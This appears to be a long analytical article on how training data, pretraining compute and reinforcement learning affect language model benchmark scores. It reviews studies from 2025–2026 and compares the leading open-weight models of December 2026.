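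A compute multiplier avoids this problem. The DCLM model scored higher after 140 billion tokens than the FineWeb-Edu model did after 280 billion, so FineWeb-Edu would need more than twice the compute to match it. Two training lengths aren't enough to tell whether the multiplier rises or falls with scale.

A dataset's lead can be smaller in larger models. Nemotron-CC-HQ beat DCLM on MMLU by 12 points in Nezhurina's 1.7-billion-parameter models, but by only 5.6 in Su's 8-billion-parameter models, also after a trillion tokens. Su and colleagues varied only 73% of the training text, which may explain part of the difference. On CommonsenseQA, the lead was 12 or 13 points in both experiments.

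Su and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, almost half of them from their full dataset. It scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on the same amount of text, but only half a point higher on average over ten tests. Meta's training procedure differed as well as its data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of data than the shorter runs are.

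The largest controlled comparison used about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took almost 70 times as much, and the same datasets may not keep the same advantage at that scale.

### Data for particular languages

A developer can save far more compute by training for one purpose. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes LilMoo, a small Hindi model trained from scratch at the University of Bonn. The better of its two versions has 670 million parameters and was trained on 356 billion tokens, about half Hindi and half English. Training it took 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. After correction for guessing, LilMoo averaged 9.9% on six Hindi tests, compared with 4.1% for Qwen3-0.6B.

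Both models score much closer to chance than to 100%. LilMoo won four of the six tests, and more than a third of its total came from one of them, in which the model fills in a missing name or other entity. Qwen3-0.6B did better on the two broad knowledge tests, scoring 31% to LilMoo's 27% on a Hindi version of MMLU and 30% to 28% on MILU, which covers Indian subjects. The team chose these six tests from ten candidates, largely by checking which ones tracked the progress of an earlier LilMoo model, which may have favoured LilMoo.

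Most of Qwen's training was on other languages, code and maths, so the hundredfold difference doesn't measure how efficiently the two models learned Hindi. LilMoo's tokeniser probably helped too. On a sample of mostly Hindi and English words, it used about 1.5 tokens per word, compared with 3.1 for the tokeniser of the earlier Qwen2.5.

*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* reports controlled experiments by DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in showing large effects. The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Replacing the English half with its own selection of English data improved scores in the other language in 12 of the 13 cases, by an average of 3.9% in relative terms. Replacing both halves improved them by 16.9%. The comparison data came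 from DCLM and FineWeb2, which were already filtered, so these are gains over good public datasets.

DatologyAI bases its claim of 4 to 10 times less compute on comparisons between its larger runs and other developers' models. For example, its 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, beat SmolLM3-3B and Granite-4.0-3B on multilingual tests with about a tenth of their compute. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, and the compute figures exclude the compute used to generate over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full collection.

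DatologyAI also compared its models with specialist models such as Sarvam-1, for Indian languages, and Tri-7B, for Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The specialist models did about as well as DatologyAI's in the languages they were built for, but much worse on average across all 13 languages.

### What 92 finished models can show

Controlled experiments are expensive, so Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, looked for patterns in existing models. They collected 92 dense base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and recorded each one's architecture and mix of training text. Because many developers hadn't published that mix, the researchers also had every model write thousands of passages without a prompt and classified the results as web text, code, books and so on.

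They then trained a program to predict benchmark scores, first from N and D alone and then with the design features added. The extra features reduced the average error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

| Average error, in points | Always guessing the median score | Using N and D | Adding design features | Reduction from the added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
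| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

LAMBADA gained the most. The smallest gains, about 3%, were on MathQA and LogiQA2, which test mathematical and logical reasoning. On MMLU, size and data removed about two thirds of the error, and the design features removed only another half point. Size and data were much less informative on HumanEval, which makes sense because the share of code in the training text varies so much between models.

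The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful design features. Models with more than about 20–25% code tended to do better on HumanEval but worse on language tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. Liu and colleagues conclude that 15–25% code is a reasonable compromise between coding and language performance.

These correlations can predict how a similar model will score, but they can't show what would happen if a developer changed only one design choice. Developers usually change several things at once, and newer models tend to have both better data and newer architectures. For example, grouped-query attention mainly saves memory, yet in one of Liu and colleagues' checks it had a larger positive association with accuracy than the other architectural choices they highlight, though with wide uncertainty. This association probably arose because the developers who adopted it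 also trained their models better in other ways.

The 92 models also aren't independent, because models from the same family often share nearly all their design choices. Developers may never release their failed models, so some bad design choices may be missing from the sample. With the total number of training tokens (D) fixed, each extra token of code replaces a token of something else, so lower language scores could come from having less ordinary text rather than from the code itself.

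Liu and colleagues tested the code finding by training 460-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, varying the share of code. About 8% code gave the best results on language tests alone, and 15–25% was best for language and code together, much as the correlations had suggested. Because the researchers set the mix, the runs are evidence of cause and effect, but only for small models early in training.

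## The best score reached at each level of compute

Most of the regressions above estimate what a typical model scores for its compute. A developer planning a training run may care more about what a good team could achieve with that compute. *Prescriptive Scaling*, by Zhang and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford, tries to estimate this using scores from about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For a given amount of pretraining compute, the best scores on four of the six benchmarks barely changed from one period to the next, while the best mathematics scores kept rising.

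### Fitting a curve to the top 2%

The highest score at each level of compute is the simplest measure, but it tends to rise as a ranking attracts more entries, and a single odd model can set it. One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, which its maker named "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base reached only 36% and 8%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used quantile regression to estimate a capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. Ordinary regression penalises a curve equally for being too high or too low, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. In this quantile regression, a model that scores r above the curve adds a penalty of 0.98r, and a model that scores r below it adds only 0.02r. Raising the curve by a small amount d therefore lowers the total penalty by 0.98d for each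 model above it and adds 0.02d for each model below it. These changes cancel out when 2% of models are above the curve.

The curve itself is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + β log₁₀ C))

Here C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The constants a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues don't allow β to be negative, so the curve never falls as compute grows.

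At 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens, the boundaries are:

| Benchmark | Score that 2% of models exceed |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% |
| BBH | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% |
| MuSR | 53.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% |

These scores come from Hugging Face's testing procedure, so they aren't directly comparable with developers' own figures, such as Microsoft's 56.1% for phi-4 on GPQA. The boundary also depends on who submits models. If most entries are quick fine-tunes by hobbyists, a well-funded developer may be able to beat the top 2% fairly easily.

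### Testing the curves on later models

To test whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on Hugging Face's ranking into four periods. The first ran to June 2024, and the other three covered three months each, through March 2025. They fitted a curve to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. If the forecast were perfect, 98% would fall below the curve.

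On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of models was within two percentage points of that target, which doesn't mean that the curve predicted scores to within two points. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many models from the second period scored above the curve fitted to the first.

The test is easier to pass than it looks because the periods share many base models, and the best results would be expected to stay about the same when people keep fine-tuning the same base model. At least 1,000 models in the last period were fine-tunes of base models that had appeared in an earlier period. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 entries across the four periods.

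Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 models that weren't on the ranking, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries stayed above the best of these models on every benchmark except MATH Level 5, which had several clear exceptions. This test is more useful because it includes new base models, but in a breakdown of 1,346 of the added models by base model, only 171 are listed under the main new ones, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B. A boundary can also stay above later models simply because it is too high.

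### How much compute improves the forecast

Base models often score lower than others trained with less compute, but the best post-trained score rarely falls as compute grows. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts the score a model could reach after post-training more reliably than it predicts the base model's score.

That is plausible, especially since giving models the same practice on a test also brought their ranking by score closer to their ranking by compute. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because each base model contributes one score, while the boundary uses the best of many fine-tunes, often dozens per base model. The best of many attempts varies less than a single attempt, so the boundary would look smoother even if post-training revealed nothing about a model's potential.

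The S-curve also seems to gain surprisingly little over a flat line that ignores compute. The table shows how four kinds of boundary performed on the next period's models, averaged over the six benchmarks. Calibration error is the average gap between the intended 98% and the actual share of models below the boundary, measured separately within ranges of compute.

| Boundary | Calibration error | Average penalty |
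|---|---|---|
| One score for all levels of compute | 3.60% | 0.00623 |
| A separate score for each range of compute | 2.81% | 0.00500 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.41% | 0.00492 |
| S-curve | 2.21% | 0.00493 |

Calibration error understates how badly the flat line fits. If the line is at 60% and no small model scores above 30%, then 100% of the small models are below the line instead of 98%. That is an error of only two points, although the line is at least 30 points too high for them.

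The flat line's average penalty is 0.0013 higher than the S-curve's. Each point of excess height adds 0.02 points (0.0002) to a model's penalty, so the difference is equivalent to placing the boundary 6.5 points too high for every model. Knowing the compute therefore helps moderately in forecasting the best scores. The shape of the curve matters much less, since using a separate score for each range of compute does almost as well as the S-curve.

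### Mathematics and knowledge at 13 billion parameters

How much post-training can raise scores depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, base models score close to the boundary for post-trained models. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, base models score far below it, and post-training raises scores a great deal at every level of compute.

Zhang and colleagues fitted another model to see what this means for small models. It predicts the log-odds of the boundary from the number of parameters and the release date, and lets the effect of size change over time. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it gives these boundaries:

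| | Start of the data | End of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The best small models now score near the maximum in mathematics but only about half the maximum on MMLU-Pro, where larger models still do clearly better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge remains limited by scale. One likely reason is that a model needs parameters to store facts, while a method for solving equations needs fewer parameters and applies to many problems.

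Size still appears to help with mathematics. In log-odds, its estimated effect at the end of the data is larger on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro, at 0.76 against 0.47 per unit of log size. If those are natural logarithms, doubling a 13-billion-parameter model would raise the MATH boundary from 94% to about 96%, and the MMLU-Pro boundary from 52% to about 60%. The gain on MATH is small in points because the boundary is already close to 100%, so a harder mathematics test might show a large advantage for bigger models.

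The same contrast affects Hooker's argument that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. When Zhang and colleagues repeated her analysis on separate benchmarks, small models beat large ones much less often on MMLU-Pro and GPQA than on MATH Level 5. Hooker had used Hugging Face's older ranking, which Zhang and colleagues divided into four periods. By the third period, extra compute clearly raised the best scores only on MMLU.

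### Why small models improved while low-compute models did not

The 94% for small models seems to conflict with another result from Zhang and colleagues. Among the newly tested models, the MATH Level 5 boundary rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at low compute.

The two results are compatible because the first sorts models by parameters and the second by compute. Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model of the same size on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for Qwen3, would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times as much. That model would count as small in the first analysis and as high-compute in the second.

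Extra tokens probably explain only part of the improvement. For models on the ranking, the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is 54%, and less than three times the compute seems unlikely to add another 40 points. Better mathematics data and reasoning training must have contributed too.

It is less clear whether these newer recipes need high compute to work, because few recent models were trained with low compute. Developers now over-train even their smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The boundary at low compute may have stayed flat because newer recipes don't help there, or because hardly anyone has tried them.

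In a group of mostly closed models whose compute is known or estimated, GPQA Diamond scores rise with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition do not. Many of these models may be near the maximum score on MATH Level 5, and developers differ in how much reasoning training they use.

### Checking the mathematics scores for contamination

The rise in mathematics scores could also come from contamination. All the models came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on its questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this using AIME 2025, whose problems appeared in February 2025, so models released before then could not have trained on them.

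If scores on both tests follow S-curves in compute, their log-odds should rise roughly in a straight line with each other. The researchers therefore fitted

log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × later

where "later" is 1 for models released after the AIME problems and 0 for the rest. If later models had memorised AIME answers, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive.

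With 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is no clear sign of widespread contamination, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The test could also miss contamination if later models had memorised more of MATH-500, because that would raise their predicted AIME scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B seemed to have memorised much of MATH-500, so this is a realistic concern. A positive γ wouldn't prove contamination either, because newer reasoning training may help more on hard competition problems than on MATH-500.

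### Reinforcement learning after more pretraining

A capability boundary describes models after post-training but counts only their pretraining compute. Leaving out post-training compute makes most sense if the benefit of post-training depends on how much pretraining came before it. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Olmo 3 7B, an open-weight model from AI2. AI2 publishes copies of the model saved during pretraining, so the researchers could apply the same post-training to copies with different amounts of pretraining.

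They fine-tuned each copy on written examples and then used reinforcement learning. The task was to write step-by-step instructions for practical goals, such as maintaining a turnstile or making a stew. A judge model with 8 billion parameters failed any answer containing a mistake serious enough to keep someone from reaching the goal. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time.

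| | After 10% of pretraining | After all of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Score before post-training | 16.0 | 21.6 |
| Gain from reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 20.3 |

Fine-tuning on examples added between 3.4 and 5.4 points to each copy's score. If the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can be added together, the gap between the copies grew from about 6 points before post-training to more than 20 afterwards. Measured in log-odds, reinforcement learning still helped the fully pretrained copy about four times as much, so the difference in gains isn't caused by measuring in percentage points.

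The difference between the two copies before post-training greatly understated the value of the extra pretraining. The reinforcement learning recipe would have seemed to hardly work if it had been tried only on the early copy.

This result comes from one model and one task, and the judge that scored the answers also supplied the reward in training. In separate runs on three finished models, the gains were 9 to 11 points when OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the answers, compared with 10 to 13 under the original judge, so most of that improvement was real. Chang and colleagues don't report the same check for the partly trained copies. The early copy may also have been at a disadvantage because it came from the middle of a long run, presumably before the learning rate had fallen much. A run planned to end at that point would probably have produced a better model.

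### Separating the effects of size, tokens and data

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They used chess because doing this with large language models would be extremely expensive. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

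Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

R = f(loss) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at the reference amount, which depends on the loss after pretraining. The second describes how quickly the score rises with more reinforcement learning.

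Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the reference compute increased. Pretraining loss predicted these scores better than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the token count. Among models pretrained on the same number of tokens, larger ones improved only slightly faster.

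For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When total compute was small, extra pretraining helped more, because reinforcement learning could do little to improve a weak model.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics when they post-trained 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model. The versions had been pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens, each finishing with a short stretch of training at a falling learning rate. Those with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. All had the same number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of size in language models. The straight-line formula also applies only while scores are well below their ceiling.

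Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, did vary model size, and found that the choice of pretraining text had a larger effect on the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then tested two changes separately. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its MATH scores before and after reinforcement learning but didn't increase the gain. Training the smaller model on an additional 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning increased the gain substantially. The larger model took four times as much pretraining compute, while the extra text took only 20% more. So additional pretraining can help because of what the added text contains as well as how much there is.

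Reinforcement learning can also work much earlier in pretraining than the Olmo 3 result might suggest. It raised Bansal and colleagues' model from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. The pretraining text was 20% mathematics, which probably helped. The 18% includes only the runs that worked, and some runs on the earliest checkpoints didn't improve the score at all.

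### When a model can learn from its own attempts

Part of the explanation is that the reinforcement learning method used in these experiments compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. With a success rate p and n independent attempts, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

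1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts per question, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets a mixture of right and wrong answers on fewer than 1% of questions. That share rises to 34% at a 5% success rate and 99% at 50%, then falls back to 34% at 95%. More pretraining should therefore increase the gain at first and eventually reduce it, as the model masters the task.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found this decline in controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning added little when pretraining had already covered much of the relevant material. The improvement was largest when pretraining included only a few difficult problems. In that case, the chance of solving a longer problem at least once in 128 attempts rose by more than 22 percentage points.

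The formula can't fully explain the Olmo 3 result. When reinforcement learning began, the early copy succeeded about 20% of the time and the final copy about 26%, so both should have produced plenty of mixed successes and failures. The early copy may have succeeded mostly on easy goals, leaving it little to learn from the hard ones. Or it may have lacked practical knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't supply.

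Reinforcement learning may also fail to improve a model that can already do each part of a task. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some models could reliably carry out every operation but never produced a complete solution during reinforcement learning, and they didn't improve. After modest training on worked examples of combined operations, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

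A model's ordinary score can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will gain from reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues found that the chance of success over several attempts predicted results after reinforcement learning fairly well. By contrast, *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared five ways of preparing a model using data without written-out reasoning, and the version that scored lowest before reinforcement learning scored highest after it. That version rose from 27.5% to 61.1%, while the other four started between 45.9% and 48.8% and gained at most 10.3 points. Its preparation may have taught it useful material while making it worse at writing out its reasoning, a habit that reinforcement learning could quickly restore.

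## The leading open-weight models of 2026

In December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also one of the largest. Among the models below it, size and compute predicted rank much less well. Amazon's Ergo outscored a Kimi model with almost twice as many active parameters, and DeepSeek took only months to produce a smaller model that matched its own flagship. Training compute has also become harder to estimate, because the usual formula leaves out a growing part of it.

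### Sizes, compute and a common score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes two general rankings. Its Intelligence Index averages the results of a set of tests that the company revises from time to time. Its Progress Index puts models released years apart on one scale by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The table gives Progress Index scores reported on 3 December by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

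| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Progress Index v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | – | – | – | 337 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | – | – | 323 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – | below 323 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | about 20 trillion (inferred) | about 6.6 × 10²⁴ (inferred) | at most 323 |
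| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – |

A dash marks a figure not given here, though the developer may have published it. The two limits on scores follow from Raschka's article. Ergo led the American open-weight models, so Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra can't have scored higher than Ergo. The calculation of Kimi K3's limit is below.

Only *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports both the model size and the number of training tokens, the two inputs to the formula 6ND. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size but not its token count, so the formula yields only a rate of 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion training tokens. At that rate, Kimi K3 used more compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro if Moonshot trained it on more than about 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already used that many tokens for the previous generation, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so K3 probably did use more compute.

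Comparing scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index can be misleading. Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on version 4.1, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, while Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 55 for its successor in October. The scale had presumably become harder, since Anthropic's scores also fell, from 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 in the earlier ranking to 53 for the newer Fable 5.1 in the later one.

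A model's name doesn't fully identify what someone tested, either. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and three days later documented that it had replaced its online service without changing the model names.

Among the open-weight models scored on version 4.1, the largest, Kimi K3, had a clear lead in the summer. The next, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. This lead is consistent with Moonshot's view that pretraining had to catch up. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued that open developers had quickly improved reinforcement learning and long reasoning while leaving their base models at around a trillion parameters.

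Scores had followed compute less closely in April. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, so it would have needed about 50 trillion training tokens to use as much compute as V4 Pro. All three models came out at about the same time, so Kimi K2.6 lacked the advantage of being newer that the smaller models in Hooker's pairs had. But the gap is only two points, and the models were scored after post-training.

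### DeepSeek's large and small models

DeepSeek's two V4 models come closest to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek trained both on nearly the same number of tokens, with the same main changes to the architecture, and used 3.9 times as much compute for the larger one.

The benefit of the extra compute depended on the task. In DeepSeek's own tests, Flash scored lower than Pro on knowledge, which the company attributes to Flash's smaller size. On reasoning, Flash scored about as well as Pro when allowed to think for longer. On agent tasks, which involve using tools over many steps, it matched Pro on several benchmarks but scored lower on the hardest ones.

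Flash may not need more computation than Pro, even when it reasons at greater length. Flash has 13 billion active parameters and Pro has 49 billion, so Flash can generate about 3.8 times as many tokens with the same amount of arithmetic, ignoring attention.

DeepSeek then improved the small model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the new base model performs on par with V4 Pro's while activating far fewer parameters, and it has the lowest loss of the three base models on all of DeepSeek's held-out sets. Its world knowledge is also comparable to V4 Pro's, which weakens the explanation that Flash knew less because it was smaller, unless DeepSeek gave the new model many more inactive parameters. DeepSeek credits more diverse training data, including images. More training tokens could also have contributed, so the result is good evidence against relying on active parameters to predict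 performance but weaker evidence about total compute.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro above Amazon Ergo

Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, almost four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but Ergo scored 14 points lower on the Progress Index. Leading proprietary models had taken about 12 weeks to improve by that much.

The models released earlier scored higher, but they are also larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", which makes it nearly three times as large as Ergo. If it activates about as many parameters per token as Kimi K3, it also needs 1.9 times as much compute as Ergo for each training token.

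Scale alone can't be the reason, however, because Kimi K3 had the same advantage and still scored below Ergo. Raschka measures how far an open model is behind by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score to when the open model's weights came out. This lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, released in late July, and 175 days for Ergo, released on 1 December. A proprietary model had therefore reached Kimi K3's score by late April, but none reached Ergo's score of 323 until about 9 June, so Kimi K3 must have scored less than 323.

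Moonshot then gained more than 14 points in just over three months without moving to a larger class of model. The company highlights advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, which look more like the result of targeted data and post-training than of scale in general. Further pretraining could also have helped. In either case, Moonshot ranks above Ergo more because of the changes it made between the two models than because of the size difference.

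Size may still have made those improvements larger. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, extra pretraining increased the gains from reinforcement learning. But having 1.9 times the compute wouldn't have been a strong reason to expect a higher score. Given the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from one developer, the model with more compute would score higher about 62% of the time.

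### MiniCPM5 above Muse Glimmer

A small model can outscore another that uses more than ten times as many parameters per token. In an article of 2 December 2026, Artificial Analysis reports an Intelligence Index score of 11 for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B and 6 for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. MiniCPM5 comes from OpenBMB, a lab founded by a Tsinghua University research group and the company ModelBest. The model has 15 billion parameters and activates 2.77 billion of them per token. Artificial Analysis reports that this is 91% fewer than Muse Glimmer activates, which implies that Muse Glimmer uses all of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token.

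Training takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token for MiniCPM5 and 1.8 × 10¹¹ for Muse Glimmer, so OpenBMB would have needed about 11 times as many tokens as Meta to use the same compute. If OpenBMB used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, MiniCPM5 took more compute only if Meta used less than about 3 trillion. That would be very little for a recent model, so MiniCPM5 almost certainly beat Muse Glimmer with less pretraining compute, as well as with fewer total and active parameters.

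The remaining explanations are the training recipe and the amount of reasoning each model does during the test. MiniCPM5 is a reasoning model and generates 84,000 tokens per task on average. With the same amount of computation, Meta's Muse Glimmer could generate only about 7,800. If Muse Glimmer writes short answers, the scores reflect how each model uses compute during the test as well as how it was trained.

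The index also rewards declining to answer over guessing wrong, which has little to do with how many facts a model has stored. In version 5.0, 10% of the total depends on how many factual questions a model gets right and another 5% on how well it avoids giving false answers (Raschka, 2026). A model that declined to answer instead of guessing could gain up to 5 points, which is as large as the whole gap between these two models. MiniCPM5 scores higher than the much larger Qwen3.8 27B on the test behind those weights (−2 against −6). A model this small seems more likely to have done so by declining to answer than by storing more facts, though Artificial Analysis describes knowledge as one of its relative strengths and may be right.

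The larger model still scores higher when MiniCPM5 is compared with K2 Horizon MoVA, another small mixture of experts. K2 Horizon MoVA has 2.4 times the total parameters and 1.4 times the active parameters, and it scores 14. It also generates slightly more tokens per task, at 96,000.

### Compute that 6ND leaves out

The formula 6ND was designed for pretraining, in which a developer passes a known amount of text through one model once. The leading models of 2026 were trained in much more complicated ways.

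Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine complete versions of Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to match all nine. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek similarly trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. Estimating V4 Pro's training compute by multiplying its parameters by its 33 trillion pretraining tokens leaves out the compute used to train and distill the specialists.

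*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives one clue to its extent. During training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run commands. Suppose the model wrote 50,000 tokens in each, which is a guess. That makes about 2.6 trillion tokens. At 2N operations to write each token and 6N to train on it, the total would be

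8 × 104 billion × 2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or as much as pretraining Kimi K3 on 3.4 trillion tokens. With ten times as many tokens per sandbox, reinforcement learning would cost as much as pretraining the model on 34 trillion. The higher figure is unlikely, since Moonshot reports that it can keep an experiment with million-token contexts within a few hundred GPUs. Some sandboxes also served only for evaluation or grading. Even so, outsiders can't tell whether the missing compute is a small correction or a substantial part of the total.

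Distillation creates a similar gap during pretraining. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training both models for a trillion tokens with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as teacher. Nemotron 3.5 Super has 12 billion active parameters, so 6ND gives 7.2 × 10²² FLOP for this stage. If its teacher was *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 55 billion active parameters, the teacher's predictions took another 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula would then cover only about 40% of the stage's compute, even excluding the compute used to train the teacher.

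The estimate of 2N operations per generated token also becomes inaccurate in long contexts, because attention needs additional operations to process earlier tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, but with a million tokens of context, its new attention design lets it generate a token with only 27% as many operations, adjusted for numerical precision. V4 Flash needs 10% as many as V3.2.

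### Tokens generated per task

Knowing exactly how much compute was used to train a model wouldn't be enough to determine its score, because the same trained model can use very different amounts of compute to answer a question. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 open-weight checkpoints from eleven families on seven benchmarks and measured the energy the chips used. The checkpoints range from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters, so they don't include the largest models in the table above.

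Among models grouped by the hardware needed to run them, the number of tokens generated per attempt differed 6- to 14-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Energy per token varied separately, by a factor of 3 to 10. Total energy had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with the number of tokens generated, but only 0.28 to 0.52 with the number of active parameters.

Many of these models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Yang and Armour compared the two modes in 44 pairs, using the same weights on the same hardware. Reasoning increased energy use about 3.7-fold on average, but its effect on scores depended heavily on the model family. Training compute was identical within each pair, so no formula based on N and D could predict the difference in scores.

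In every hardware group, a model using reasoning had the highest score, but some model without reasoning came within five points of it using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. The energy difference was much larger in one pair of models. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 79.5 without reasoning and used 49 watt-hours, compared with 77.6 and 1,307 watt-hours for Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning.

Testers also affect scores by limiting how long a model's answers can be. Yang and Armour cut answers off at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and marked an answer wrong if it had not reached its conclusion by then. Allowing longer answers raised some scores considerably but used up to 6.1 times as much energy. A model that reasons correctly but at length could therefore overtake a concise one when the limit rises.

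Public rankings tend to show models at the settings that use the most compute per answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro offers three levels of reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the highest-scoring setting for its Progress Index charts. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it is less useful for judging how efficiently a developer turned training compute into ability, because part of the score can come from the compute the model uses when it answers.

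### Magic's fiftyfold saving

One way to avoid these problems is to compare base models on held-out loss, before post-training and without generated reasoning. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) does this and reports that the startup matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, a much larger difference between recipes than in most of the studies above.

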